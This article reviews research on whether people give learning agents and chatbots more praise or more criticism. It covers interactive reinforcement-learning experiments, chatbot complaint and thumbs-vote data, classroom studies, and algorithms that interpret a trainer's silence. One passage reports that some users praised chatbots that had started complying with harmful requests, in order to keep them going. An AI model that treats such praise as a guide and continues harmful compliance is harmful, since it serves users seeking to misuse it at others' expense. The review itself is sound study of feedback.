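Some systems receive only punishment because their designers gave people no way to reward them. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reviews agents that learn from signals such as brain activity. Most of them detect the electrical response that occurs when a person notices an error, and treat its absence as approval or as no feedback. Their data would contain no explicit rewards even if the person liked most of what the agent did, so the data cannot reveal a negativity bias. The review says human feedback is generally biased towards the positive, and suggests that leaving out positive signals could make complex tasks harder to learn, although it calls for more research on this.

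### The trainers and the setting

The surplus of praise does not seem to depend on any one feature of these experiments. It appeared with a cartoon robot, with agents that had no face, and when people thought they were judging a recording. It also appeared when players earned more money for training the agent well, and among most of the online workers in the maze experiment. Those workers were less uniformly positive than the students who trained Tetris agents, but they also trained different agents on a different task, so the difference cannot be attributed specifically to their being paid.

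In all these experiments, people had agreed to spend a session giving feedback and had little else to do. Rewarding the agent took as little effort as punishing it. Someone whose robot vacuum has just cleaned the kitchen hasn't agreed to give feedback and may see no reason to stop and press a button. The virtual workshop of Coroiu and colleagues was a little closer to that situation because people had crates to sort. Even there, those who chose when to give feedback were mostly positive.

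Players in Sophie's Kitchen averaged 77 messages per 100 actions. The rate rose over the first three quarters of the session, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected players to lose interest. Players said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping the robot learn, even though the robot did not react immediately. This pattern does not suggest that they held back praise as the robot became more competent.

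Such a high rate of response is also hard to reconcile with a strong negativity bias. Suppose a trainer marks 77% of an agent's actions, with at most one mark per action, and the agent is right 90% of the time. Even if the trainer punishes every error, they must also reward at least 74% of the right actions. A trainer who punished every error but rewarded only a tenth of the right actions would respond to just 19% of all actions. Researchers who instruct people to give frequent feedback, or exclude those who give very little, are therefore unlikely to see many trainers who respond mainly to errors. Knox and Stone removed three people from the maze experiment for giving too little feedback, and Knox and colleagues removed several from the Tetris experiments for the same reason. These exclusions made practical sense, since an agent cannot learn much from a trainer who hardly responds, but they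 may have removed some people who would respond only to errors.

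## Feedback to chatbots is mostly negative

People use chatbots to get answers, not to train them, and any feedback they give usually comes in their next message. These messages are the strongest evidence that people give machines more blame than praise. In one widely used collection of conversations, complaints, corrections and repeated requests outnumber thanks by about ten to one. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do not show the same imbalance.

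### Complaints and thanks in conversation

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, worked with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between members of the public and 25 language models. One of them read the first 300 conversations in which the user wrote more than once, set aside those that were offensive or not in English, and labelled feedback in the remaining 223. They found 101 cases, in five categories:

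| Category | What the user does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Explains the same request again | 37 |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have included | 24 |
| Point out an error and correct it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Point out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Positive feedback | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The first four categories count as negative, which gives 92 negative cases and 9 positive ones. Requests for clarification are the most doubtful, because they often imply that the answer was on the right track. Without them, the ratio falls from about 10 to 1 to about 7.6 to 1. Rephrasing is also ambiguous, since users may realise that their own question was unclear. If only messages in which users tell the chatbot it was wrong count as negative, the ratio is 31 to 9, or about 3.4 to 1. Negative feedback is more common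 on every count, but with only nine positive cases, even the ratio on the broadest definition could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 1 to about 20 to 1.

To get a larger sample, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model search the whole collection for feedback. It found 173,859 cases, with about 15 negative for each positive. But the model was not very accurate. On the hand-labelled conversations, 58 of the 134 cases it reported were real (a precision of 0.43), and it found 58% of the real cases (a recall of 0.58). For example, when a chatbot explained how it worked and the user asked "Can I make you on my own computer?", the model labelled this as a request for clarification, although it is probably a new question. The model never confused praise with criticism among the real cases it found, but false alarms could still distort the ratio, so the hand count is better evidence despite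 its smaller size.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every message after the first in 109 conversations from LMSYS and WildChat, which gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. Positive feedback was rare, and negative feedback was common in later messages. But the labels were broad. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages counted as feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Liu and colleagues treat a request like "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a sign that the first answer fell short. If nearly every follow-up counts as feedback and hardly any of it is positive, the negative category includes a lot of ordinary conversation.

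Software developers at Google show a similar imbalance. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) used a language model to rate the sentiment of about 30,000 messages that 372 developers wrote in reply to a coding assistant. About 7% of the messages were negative and 1% were positive. But when two of the researchers checked a sample, they agreed with only 75% of the "neutral" labels. Since neutral messages were about ten times as common as positive and negative ones combined, errors in those labels could considerably change the ratio of negative to positive messages.

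ChatGPT's users look much more satisfied. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a large sample of conversations automatically. According to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), positive follow-ups were more than four times as frequent as negative ones by mid-2025, and about twice as frequent for technical help. This is hard to reconcile with the Google result from the same spring, unless the two classifiers counted different things as satisfaction. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the methods, reports that human raters barely agreed about the quality of these interactions (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The ChatGPT figure is therefore weak evidence against a surplus of complaints, but it shows how much the result can depend on how satisfaction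 is defined.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Votes are easier to count than remarks because users themselves mark them as positive or negative. The largest published count is in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Of its 563,612 ratings from October 2024 to November 2025, 79.8% were thumbs-up. The monthly share never fell below 72.8% and rose to over 83% by the end.

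Two smaller products also got more positive than negative votes, by narrower margins. *ClinQueryAgent* (2026) describes an assistant that answers general practice staff's questions about groups of patients. Its responses were followed by the question "Was this useful?", and users gave 29 thumbs up and 18 thumbs down, and didn't respond 307 times. At least some of the negative votes came from people who had made requests it did not support, such as editing a user account. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports on a tool that comments on research papers. Its users saw 27,587 comments, of which they upvoted 407 and downvoted 283.

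In these three products, between 59% and 80% of votes were positive. The developers in the Google study voted on only 0.6% of turns, and Nam and colleagues do not report how many of those votes were positive. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found votes on fewer than 2% of its tools' reports. Hearts on Meta's chatbot can only be positive, so counting them cannot show whether feedback is mostly positive or negative.

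Votes may miss some of the most serious complaints. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes tests in which people saw unsatisfactory answers and had to find a way to report them. They readily chose the thumbs buttons for unhelpful or irrelevant answers. For what they considered harmful answers or technical problems, some looked for another option instead, especially if they thought the thumbs were only for voting. If users do the same in real products, the share of thumbs-down understates how often they object to something.

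### Corrections get better answers

Don-Yehiya and colleagues do not find the surplus of negative feedback surprising, because a user who corrects the chatbot may get a better answer, while one who thanks it gets little in return. Nam and colleagues offer much the same explanation. On this view, users write whatever helps them finish the task, and they need not dislike giving praise or feel failures more strongly than successes.

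This explanation holds only if corrections work, and there is some evidence that they do. Liu and colleagues had a reward model compare the answer a user had objected to with the chatbot's next answer, given the objection. The new answer was rated better 58% of the time in LMSYS and 74% of the time in WildChat, where 50% would mean no improvement. Most of the LMSYS answers came from Vicuna-13B, an early and fairly weak model, so users there often gained little by complaining.

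Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested newer models on 1,000 complaints from real conversations. They asked each model to improve the original answer, with or without seeing the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. The smaller model's rates were 53% with it and 26% without it. Another model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its verdicts on these conversations agreed only modestly with a human check, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, a complaint does seem to contain information that the chatbot can use.

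If users complain in order to get a better answer, most complaints should contain something the chatbot can act on. In 79 of the 92 negative cases in the hand-labelled conversations, the user repeated the request, supplied a correction or asked for something missing. In the other 13, the user only said that the answer was wrong. It is not obvious that users would produce this pattern if they were complaining to express disapproval.

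Users can also be expected to give praise when it gets them something. *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes a user who marks parts of an answer as good so that the chatbot will keep them in the next version. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised chatbots that had started to comply with harmful requests, apparently to get them to continue. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen ones.

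Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes provide another test, because a thumbs-down does not normally get the answer fixed right away. If complaints outnumber praise because corrections are useful, votes should not show the same surplus of complaints, and in the three products with published totals they do not. This explanation does not predict that most votes will be positive, however, because it only removes one reason to vote negatively. The balance will depend on how good the answers are and why people vote.

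The tool that comments on papers also let users mark a comment as resolved. They did so for 41% of the comments they had downvoted and 24% of those they had upvoted. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* suggests that people used this feature to dismiss comments they disagreed with, as well as to record fixes. This fits the idea that people respond more to bad output when responding gets rid of it.

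Still, the comparison between messages and votes is poorly controlled. The LMSYS conversations were mostly with weak models from 2023, while the Claude votes were on much better ones. Liu and colleagues also point out that people used LMSYS mainly to evaluate models, often with odd or badly defined tasks, whereas WildChat better reflects everyday needs. A better test would compare messages and votes from the same people using the same chatbot. The Google study collected both, but only 32 turns had both a vote and a clearly positive or negative message. The two tended to agree on those turns.

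### How often the chatbot was wrong

More complaints than praise could also mean that the chatbots were usually wrong. Nobody labelled every answer in the LMSYS collection as acceptable or not, so the error rate has to be assumed.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 answers were acceptable and 100 were failures. If users complained about 50 of the failures and gave thanks for five of the acceptable answers, complaints would outnumber thanks 10 to 1. Users would have responded to half of the failures but only one in 180 of the successes, so they would be 90 times as likely to respond to a failure as to a success. If only half of the answers were acceptable, the same ratio would mean they were 10 times as likely.

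The assumption that 90% of answers succeed is probably too generous for these chatbots. Conversations in the collection had two answers on average, or about two million in total, and the automatic search found roughly 163,000 cases of negative feedback. If only 10% of the answers were failures, users would have objected to about 82% of them, which seems too high. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite a sample of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot in which annotators found 48 errors but only 11 cases of negative feedback, so users objected to at most about 23% of the errors.

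If LMSYS users also objected to 23% of failures, about 36% of the answers would have been failures, and users would have been about 28 times as likely to respond to a failure as to a success. This estimate is rough because it relies on a rate from a different chatbot and on an inaccurate search. But if users were equally likely to respond to failures and successes, a 10 to 1 ratio would require about 91% of the answers to be failures. Even the narrowest hand count, 31 to 9, would require a failure rate of 78%. The error rate alone is therefore unlikely to explain the imbalance in the LMSYS conversations.

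Many "negative" messages do not concern a failure. In their 2026 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The first recipe may have been good. They used a model to classify whether each piece of negative feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question, and it classified only 47.9% that way. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the decisions they checked. If the same share applied to the 92 negative cases in the hand count, about 44 would remain, which is still roughly five for each positive one.

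By the same calculation, users who gave Claude four thumbs-up for every thumbs-down were equally likely to vote on acceptable and unacceptable answers if about 80% of the answers they could have voted on were acceptable. If 90% were acceptable, users were about 2.3 times as likely to vote on an unacceptable answer as on an acceptable one, which is a negativity bias even though most of the votes were positive. The share of thumbs-up may have risen over the year because the answers improved, but the kinds of conversation that people rated also changed.

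### Who responds

Because so few users vote, a small group can determine the balance. Suppose 95 of 100 users never give feedback, and the other five complain about every failure and never give praise. The pooled data would show a strong negativity bias, even though most users ignore successes and failures alike. Neither the LMSYS ratio nor the Claude votes can therefore show how common the bias is among individuals.

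Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, and 76% said they had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. Of those who answered a question about frequency, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. These figures are far above the rates in product logs, partly because many respondents came through a screening survey that asked about giving feedback. The respondents were mostly young, nearly two thirds were men, and 41% had used AI or data science tools in more than a basic way before ChatGPT. Daily users were more likely to use the buttons. Among the 78 respondents who had used none of the feedback features, the most common reason was not knowing about them.

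People who are unhappy with a chatbot may also stop using it, and so stop giving feedback. In the Google study, developers who wrote more negative messages in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to return in the next four. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that expressions of frustration were among the strongest signs that a student would not continue. Feedback may therefore become more positive over time even if neither the chatbot nor any user's standards change.

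### Whether a complaint is training

Unlike the game agents in the experiments, a chatbot normally keeps the same policy throughout a conversation. A complaint changes the chatbot's next answer because the complaint becomes part of the text it is responding to, as a new instruction would. "No, I wanted a shorter one" is partly a judgement of the last answer and partly a request for the next. Someone who writes this may not care how the chatbot behaves towards anyone else.

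Some users do seem to be trying to teach. One student in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* told the chatbot that it was wrong and should "say the correct answer and why" the next time the question came up. Others hope to influence later versions. Cooper and Zafiroglu asked 152 people who had written comments in ChatGPT's feedback box for their main reason for writing the latest one, and the most common answer was to contribute to AI development. These users' motives are closer to those of a trainer in an experiment than to those of someone who wants a working recipe.

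Developers can later turn the feedback into training data, whatever the user intended. OpenAI, for example, used answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as untrue, along with other data, to make GPT-4 less prone to inventing facts than GPT-3.5. In their 2024 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried both kinds of feedback from the LMSYS conversations. They first trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, to imitate 8,448 answers that users had praised. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the trained model's answers above the original's in 78% of comparisons. The figure was 75% for a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen conversations, so most of the gain came from training on chatbot conversations of any kind. With two other automated judges, the advantage of praised answers over random conversations was somewhat larger, at four and six percentage points.

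Don-Yehiya and colleagues then continued training with answers that users had called wrong, using only some of them to offset their greater number. This raised the win rate by another one to four percentage points, depending on the judge. They did not test a model that learned from criticism alone.

Liu and colleagues trained models towards answers that received praise and away from those that received criticism, with mixed results. Mistral-7B improved on both tests, MT-Bench (short questions) and WildBench (harder requests from real users). Vicuna-7B, which had already been trained as a chatbot, stayed about the same on MT-Bench but got worse on WildBench, where its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with feedback from LMSYS and to 24.3 with feedback from WildChat.

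Liu and colleagues also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, use the complaints to rewrite the answers users had objected to, then trained the smaller models to imitate the new versions. Vicuna's MT-Bench score rose from 6.09 to 6.68 with LMSYS complaints and to 6.86 with WildChat complaints, but its WildBench score fell to 24.5 and 23.4, respectively. Training it to imitate GPT-4o-mini's answers to randomly chosen requests, without using complaints, raised its WildBench score to almost 29. The researchers suggest that learning to guess what users left unsaid may make a model follow detailed instructions less closely.

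Automated judges may also fail to recognise improvements that come from complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) looked at real conversations where a revision that used the complaint fixed the problem and a revision without it did not. A strong language model preferred the successful revision only 34% of the time when the larger model wrote both, and 54% of the time when the smaller one did. A developer who relied on such a judge could conclude that the complaints were useless even when they led to better answers.

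## The reluctance to reward routine work

People may stop praising a machine because they have come to expect good work from it. The owner of a new robot vacuum might praise it the first time it returns to its dock, but by the thirtieth time they expect it to return and respond only when it gets stuck under the sofa. People may criticise chatbots because corrections get better answers, but this does not explain why they would stop praising a machine they used to praise.

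According to this hypothesis, once a trainer expects an action, they treat it as the default and respond only to departures from it. The reward rate a for that action falls towards zero, while the punishment rate b for failing to do it stays the same. For example, a trainer might at first reward 80% of right actions and punish 80% of wrong ones. If the reward rate drops to 5% once the robot is reliable, the trainer is 16 times as likely to punish a wrong action as to reward a right one, even though they judge the robot's work as before. A learner that treats a lack of feedback as zero reward may then gain no more reward from working than from standing idle. The hypothesis differs from policy-dependent feedback, in which a trainer may begin to punish work they used to reward.

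### Expectation, fatigue, boredom and satisfaction

A fall in the number of rewards cannot confirm the hypothesis, because people stop responding for other reasons too. A tired trainer responds less to everything. A bored trainer has seen the same action too often, and may start punishing it although nothing is wrong with it. A satisfied trainer thinks the training is finished and lets the occasional mistake pass. These explanations predict different patterns:

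| Explanation | Familiar right actions | Errors | Right actions of a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Rewards stop | Punishments continue | Rewards continue |
| Fatigue | Fewer rewards | Fewer punishments | Fewer rewards |
| Boredom | Rewards stop and punishments may begin | Fewer punishments for familiar errors | Rewards continue |
| Satisfaction | Rewards stop once the agent does well | Occasional errors go unpunished | Rewards resume if the trainer starts teaching something new |

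A good test would have an agent do the same thing correctly many times, then get it wrong, and then do something new correctly. If the trainer stopped rewarding the familiar action but still punished the error and rewarded the new action, neither fatigue nor satisfaction would explain the missing rewards well. None of the experiments below used exactly this design, but several are close enough to be informative.

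### Cobot

An early report of trainers who stopped giving feedback comes from LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where people chatted and acted out gestures by typing. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe a program that spent most of its time in the world's busy "Living Room". Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic from the newspaper, introducing two people to each other, or staying quiet. Anyone present could type "reward" or "punish". Cobot also treated gestures like hugging and spanking as weaker forms of feedback, and it learned a separate policy for each user.

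Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions, and 3,171 of them (5%) received feedback. The feedback came from 254 users, 218 of whom gave it 20 times or fewer. Two of the most active, Users M and S, had clear preferences. User M liked "roll calls", games in which people announce that they share a feeling, and the policy Cobot learned for M chose them 99% of the time. User S preferred remarks about the mood of the room, and the policy for S chose these 38% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

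Both users gave feedback less often as Cobot learned what they liked. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues give a longer account in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (2006), explaining that once Cobot seemed to be behaving as users wished, users felt no need to keep rewarding its correct actions or punishing its occasional mistakes. This fits satisfaction better than the routine-work hypothesis, which predicts that users would have kept punishing mistakes. Cederborg and colleagues later cited the 2006 article for a tendency to stop giving positive rewards once an agent seems to have learned its task, but the article describes a decline in both rewards and punishments.

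However, the records are not enough to answer the question. The 2006 article plots the total amount of feedback and users' rewards minus their punishments, but gives no separate totals for rewards and punishments. Even separate totals would not be enough, because nobody knows which of Cobot's actions User M considered mistakes.

Boredom probably also played a part. Isbell and colleagues observed that LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, and that a popular new feature could come to irritate them. User O seemed to especially dislike roll calls that came after several others or that Cobot had already done. O objected to this familiar behaviour rather than ignoring it.

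### Two tasks with opposite results

Experiments with virtual dogs provide better evidence, because the researchers knew which actions were right. In the rat-chasing task, Loftin and colleagues let each trainer stop when they thought the dog had learned to run towards the rats. In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, by Peng, Loftin and colleagues, thirty paid online workers trained a virtual dog in a house with coloured rooms. They taught it to carry out commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". The dog carried out each command one small movement at a time, and it learned the right behaviour in 90% of the tasks.

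Both teams sorted training sessions into four types, based on whether the trainer gave feedback on more than half of the right actions and on more than half of the wrong ones. Trainers who did both had a balanced strategy. Those who did so only for right actions were reward-focused, those who did so only for wrong actions were punishment-focused, and those who did neither were inactive.

| Task and trainers | Balanced | Reward-focused | Punishment-focused | Inactive |
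|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog chasing rats, volunteers | 93 | 125 | 6 | 3 |
| Dog chasing rats, paid workers | 151 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Robot chasing batteries, paid workers | 188 | 21 | 0 | 4 |
| Snake chasing birds, paid workers | 64 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Arrow chasing squares, paid workers | 43 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Dog following commands in a house, paid workers | 5 | 11 | 42 | 249 |

In the chasing tasks, people rewarded most right actions in 97% of sessions and punished most wrong ones in 74%. In the house, they rewarded most right actions in 5% of sessions and punished most wrong ones in 15%. People who mainly rewarded the agent outnumbered those who mainly punished it by 18 to 1 in the chasing tasks, but in the house, those who mainly punished it were the larger group by nearly 4 to 1.

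### The evidence from chasing

The chasing results count against the idea that people are generally reluctant to reward correct behaviour. The distribution of strategies did not differ significantly between agents shown as a dog and as a robot, or as a snake and as an arrow. However, some of the reward-focused sessions reflect who took part, because Loftin and colleagues had recruited some volunteers from dog-training groups, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad is a common method. Only four people in the second volunteer study had no experience of training dogs. The paid workers, who were not recruited for such experience, mostly gave feedback on both right and wrong actions.

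A stronger test is whether people stopped rewarding the dog as it improved. Loftin and colleagues classified the two halves of each volunteer's session separately. In 216 sessions, the trainer rewarded most correct actions in the first half, and in only five of these had the trainer stopped doing so by the second half. The routine-work hypothesis would predict many more. But this method would not detect a trainer who went from rewarding 95% of correct actions to rewarding 55%. The sessions also ended when the trainer was satisfied, which is about when routine work would begin, so people might respond differently to a robot that has been doing its job correctly for months.

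A more common change was to add punishment. Loftin, Peng and colleagues report in *Learning Something from Nothing* that 10 of the 64 sessions in the first study that began as reward-focused became balanced, often as the dog improved. They suggest that trainers may have been trying to preserve the behaviour once the dog had learned it. One trainer described allowing mistakes while the dog was new to the task and punishing them once it had "learned" the right action. This supports half of the hypothesis, since expecting the right action made the trainer more willing to punish mistakes, but these trainers kept rewarding most right actions.

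Another trainer rewarded every correct response at first, then only a random selection of them as the dog got better, and ignored errors throughout. Their reward rate fell, probably because they were following a training method, and they never developed a negativity bias.

Loftin and colleagues also tried making punishment more noticeable by having the dog cry out. About 24% of sessions were reward-focused with the cry, compared with 10% to 14% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but it does not support the idea that people punish more when they can see its effect.

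### The evidence from the house

The house experiment provides the most direct support for the hypothesis. Peng and colleagues explain that the dog often behaved correctly without any feedback, so people ignored its good behaviour and were more likely to respond when it went wrong. This makes sense because the dog inferred which task the trainer had in mind and then planned a whole route. If it guessed correctly, it could make a long series of right moves that nobody had taught it individually.

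Another explanation is that a tutorial told workers they could use punishment to signal that the dog should consider a different task. This gave them a specific reason to punish a dog heading for the wrong room, while a dog already heading for the right one needed no such signal.

The way the researchers counted right actions also made rewards look scarce. Suppose a dog makes 15 correct moves to reach the yellow room and its trainer rewards it on arrival. The trainer has rewarded every successful trip but only one right move in 15, or 7%, so the researchers would class them as someone who does not reward right actions. If the dog makes one wrong turn on the way and the trainer punishes it, the punishment rate is 100%. The trainer may be rewarding whole trips but punishing individual moves. This problem did not arise in the chasing tasks, where each trip was a single action.

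Peng and colleagues found that 27 of 85 sessions were punishment-focused for the easiest command, "move to the yellow room", compared with 15 of 222 for the two harder ones. They attribute this to the dog rarely making mistakes on the easy command. The hypothesis predicts this result, since an error stands out more when correct behaviour is the norm. But chance could produce the same pattern. A trainer who punishes 30% of errors has a 30% chance of punishing most of them if there is only one, and a 5% chance if there are ten. Sessions with very few errors will therefore look punishment-focused more often, even if trainers behave the same way in all of them.

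Workers also punished more when the dog was slow. They punished most wrong actions in 22% of sessions with a slow dog and 10% with a fast one. (These figures come from a second breakdown, which covers 352 sessions instead of 307, with similar proportions of each type.) Peng and colleagues suggest that people lost patience. Expectation does not obviously explain the difference, since the slow dog's good behaviour was no more routine than the fast dog's.

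Evidence from repeated tasks points towards satisfaction. Twenty workers trained 54 tasks more than once, and in 70% of these they gave less feedback over time. When people changed strategy, they usually became inactive. In 90% of the cases where someone went from punishment-focused to inactive, the dog had already learned the command. Peng and colleagues think these people had moved from actively training the dog to passively testing it. If they had merely come to expect good behaviour, they should have kept punishing errors. But some may have had no errors to punish, so the evidence for satisfaction is only suggestive.

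### Praise in classrooms

Teaching in schools is a human parallel, because teachers respond to both pupils' work and their conduct. A correct answer is an achievement, but teachers usually just expect pupils to sit quietly. If people are reluctant to reward what they expect, teachers are likely to praise good work more readily than good conduct.

Wheldall, Houghton and Merrett (1989), in *Natural rates of teacher approval and disapproval in British secondary school classrooms*, observed 130 teachers of pupils aged 11 to 16. The teachers generally expressed approval more often than disapproval, but most approval was for academic work and most disapproval was for inappropriate social behaviour. Classes were on task 80% of the time on average, so teachers had plenty of good conduct to praise.

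*Teachers and school administrators’ experiences with professional development feedback* reports a larger imbalance in Greek schools, where administrators who observed lessons recorded almost seven corrections of behaviour for each instance of praise for it. An even-handed teacher would produce that ratio only if pupils misbehaved about seven times as often as they behaved well. If pupils behaved well 80% of the time, as in the British classes, teachers would be about 28 times as ready to correct bad conduct as to praise good conduct. This figure is rough because conduct does not divide neatly into separate actions, and half an hour of sitting quietly could count as one good action or hundreds.

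Overall totals of approval and disapproval can hide this difference. White (1975), in *Natural rates of teacher approval and disapproval in the classroom*, combined 16 observational studies covering American school grades 1 to 12. Approval fell as pupils got older, with a marked drop after second grade, and in every later grade teachers expressed more disapproval than approval. The British teachers expressed more approval than disapproval overall, but their disapproval was still mostly about conduct. Approval may fall with age because teachers praise young children for things they expect of older ones. But pupils in different grades also had different teachers and lessons, so age may not be the only cause.

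These studies fit the hypothesis better than most of the experiments with agents do, but they do not show that expectation is the cause. A teacher who ignores a disruptive pupil may lose control of the lesson, whereas ignoring a quiet one has no immediate consequence. A pupil's answer to a question also gives the teacher a natural moment to respond, while half an hour of quiet work does not. Similarly, a robot vacuum needs its owner's attention only when something goes wrong.

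### What a learner can infer from silence

If trainers do stop rewarding routine work, their silence becomes a form of approval. A learner can make use of this if it knows when the trainer tends to be silent. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, introduced two algorithms that do so. They assume that the trainer first decides whether an action was right, with some chance e of misjudging it, and then decides whether to respond. In terms of the reward and punishment rates, the chance of silence is

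(1 − e)(1 − a) + e(1 − b) after a right action, and

e(1 − a) + (1 − e)(1 − b) after a wrong one.

Suppose the dog has no idea which of four directions is right, so that each has a 25% chance. It tries one, and the trainer is silent. With e = 0.05 and rates of either 0.9 or 0.1, the four strategies give these results:

| Strategy | a | b | Silence after a right action | Silence after a wrong action | Chance the direction is right after one silence | After two |
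|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Reward-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 14% | 86% | 5% | 1% |
| Punishment-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 86% | 14% | 67% | 93% |
| Inactive | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 25% | 25% |

Silence from a reward-focused trainer is almost as strong a sign of a wrong action as a punishment, which would reduce the chance that the action was right to 2%. Silence from a punishment-focused trainer suggests that the action was right, but less strongly than a reward, which would raise that chance to 86%. Silence from a balanced or inactive trainer provides no information, because it is equally likely after right and wrong actions. Explicit rewards and punishments mean the same thing under all four strategies, so a punishment from a reward-focused trainer, though rare, is as strong a sign of a wrong action as one from any other trainer.

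SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) makes these calculations for a trainer strategy that the programmer specifies in advance. I-SABL (inferring SABL) infers the strategy during training. If explicit feedback has shown which direction is correct when the rat comes from the left, I-SABL can check how often the trainer was silent after correct and incorrect moves in that situation, and use this pattern to interpret silence in other situations. In practice, it does both steps at once by looking for the policy that best explains all the feedback across the possible strategies.

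### How much the inference helps

Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with two learners that counted a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1. One ignored silence and the other counted it as 0. Dogs using SABL learned the right response to every rat in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the others. SABL did better because it treated feedback as evidence about which action was right instead of as points. Interpreting silence did not contribute, because the researchers had set SABL to assume a balanced trainer, whose silence gives no information about whether an action was right.

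In the second volunteer study, dogs using I-SABL, which interprets the trainer's silence, learned every response in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. The I-SABL dogs that learned every response also needed significantly fewer actions to do so than their SABL counterparts. The two algorithms learned the first half or three quarters of the responses about equally fast, as one would expect if I-SABL first had to learn its trainer's habits. Most of these trainers were reward-focused, so I-SABL was mainly learning to treat their silence as disapproval.

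Few real trainers in the chasing tasks were punishment-focused, so Loftin and colleagues tested that case with simulated trainers. The learner moved around a grid of 15 by 15 squares and had to work out which of 192 tasks the trainer had in mind. The average number of steps it needed depended heavily on what it assumed about silence:

| Simulated trainer | SABL, correct strategy | I-SABL | SABL, assuming balanced | SABL, assuming the opposite |
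|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 65 | 69 | 153 | Failed in most runs |
| Punishment-focused | 51 | 76 | 191 | Failed in most runs |

I-SABL learned more than twice as fast as a learner that ignored silence, whether the trainer focused on reward or punishment. It needed only about 15 pieces of explicit feedback from the punishment-focused trainer, compared with 54 from the reward-focused one. As it improved, it made fewer errors and received fewer punishments, but it could treat the growing silence as approval. Punishing errors and otherwise mostly staying silent can therefore be an efficient way to teach, at least when the trainer is consistent and the learner can interpret silence.

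The simulated trainers kept the same reward and punishment rates throughout, but according to the routine-work hypothesis, real trainers do not. Suppose SABL assumes a reward-focused trainer with the rates above. The trainer rewards the dog three times for running left, comes to expect that behavior, and then stops giving feedback. SABL treats each silence as evidence of an error. If the dog has had no feedback on the other directions, five silences outweigh the three rewards, and it tries a different direction even though the trainer was content. Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of silence can change during a session and suggest extending the model to allow for this.

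### Silence in Pac-Man

The Pac-Man experiment by Cederborg and colleagues also tested whether people naturally give silence a particular meaning. The 26 participants first judged recorded games without instructions about silence. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that Pac-Man would take it to mean it could have done better. Both groups went on to judge mirror images of the earlier games, so that they would evaluate the same moves without recognising them.

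The researchers used each person's feedback to guide a learning agent and averaged its score over 1,000 games:

| What the teacher heard about silence | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 462 | 413 |
| Silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| Silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

If people naturally left good moves unmarked, telling them to do so should have changed little. Instead, it made their feedback less useful, while telling them the opposite made almost no difference. This seems to count against the hypothesis, but the instructions also changed how strictly people were to judge moves. The "approval" group was told to call a move bad whenever Pac-Man could have done better, and correct only when they were sure it was the best move. The "disapproval" group was told to call reasonably good moves correct, and to call a move bad only if it was a serious mistake. The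 stricter standard may have led the "approval" group to mark many acceptable moves as bad, which alone could have made their feedback less useful.

The agent learned best when it treated silence as approval, both with feedback from people given no special instructions and with feedback from people told that silence would mean disapproval. Cederborg and colleagues considered whether people are so inclined to mean silence as approval that instructions cannot easily change it. They also found a simpler explanation in the recorded games, which the researchers had played themselves, making better moves than random play would. An agent learned more when every move was labelled good than when every move was labelled bad, so treating silence as approval would help even if people meant nothing by it.

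The same reasoning applies to any competent agent. If 90% of its actions are right and its trainer is equally likely to be silent after right and wrong ones, an action followed by silence has a 90% chance of being right. The chance is still 50% with a reward-focused trainer who rewards 90% of right actions, punishes 10% of wrong ones and never misjudges them. A learner can therefore do well by treating silence as approval, even if its trainer didn't intend it that way. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that future learners should work out what silence means for each teacher separately, since one person may say nothing about acceptable but imperfect moves while another ignores minor mistakes.

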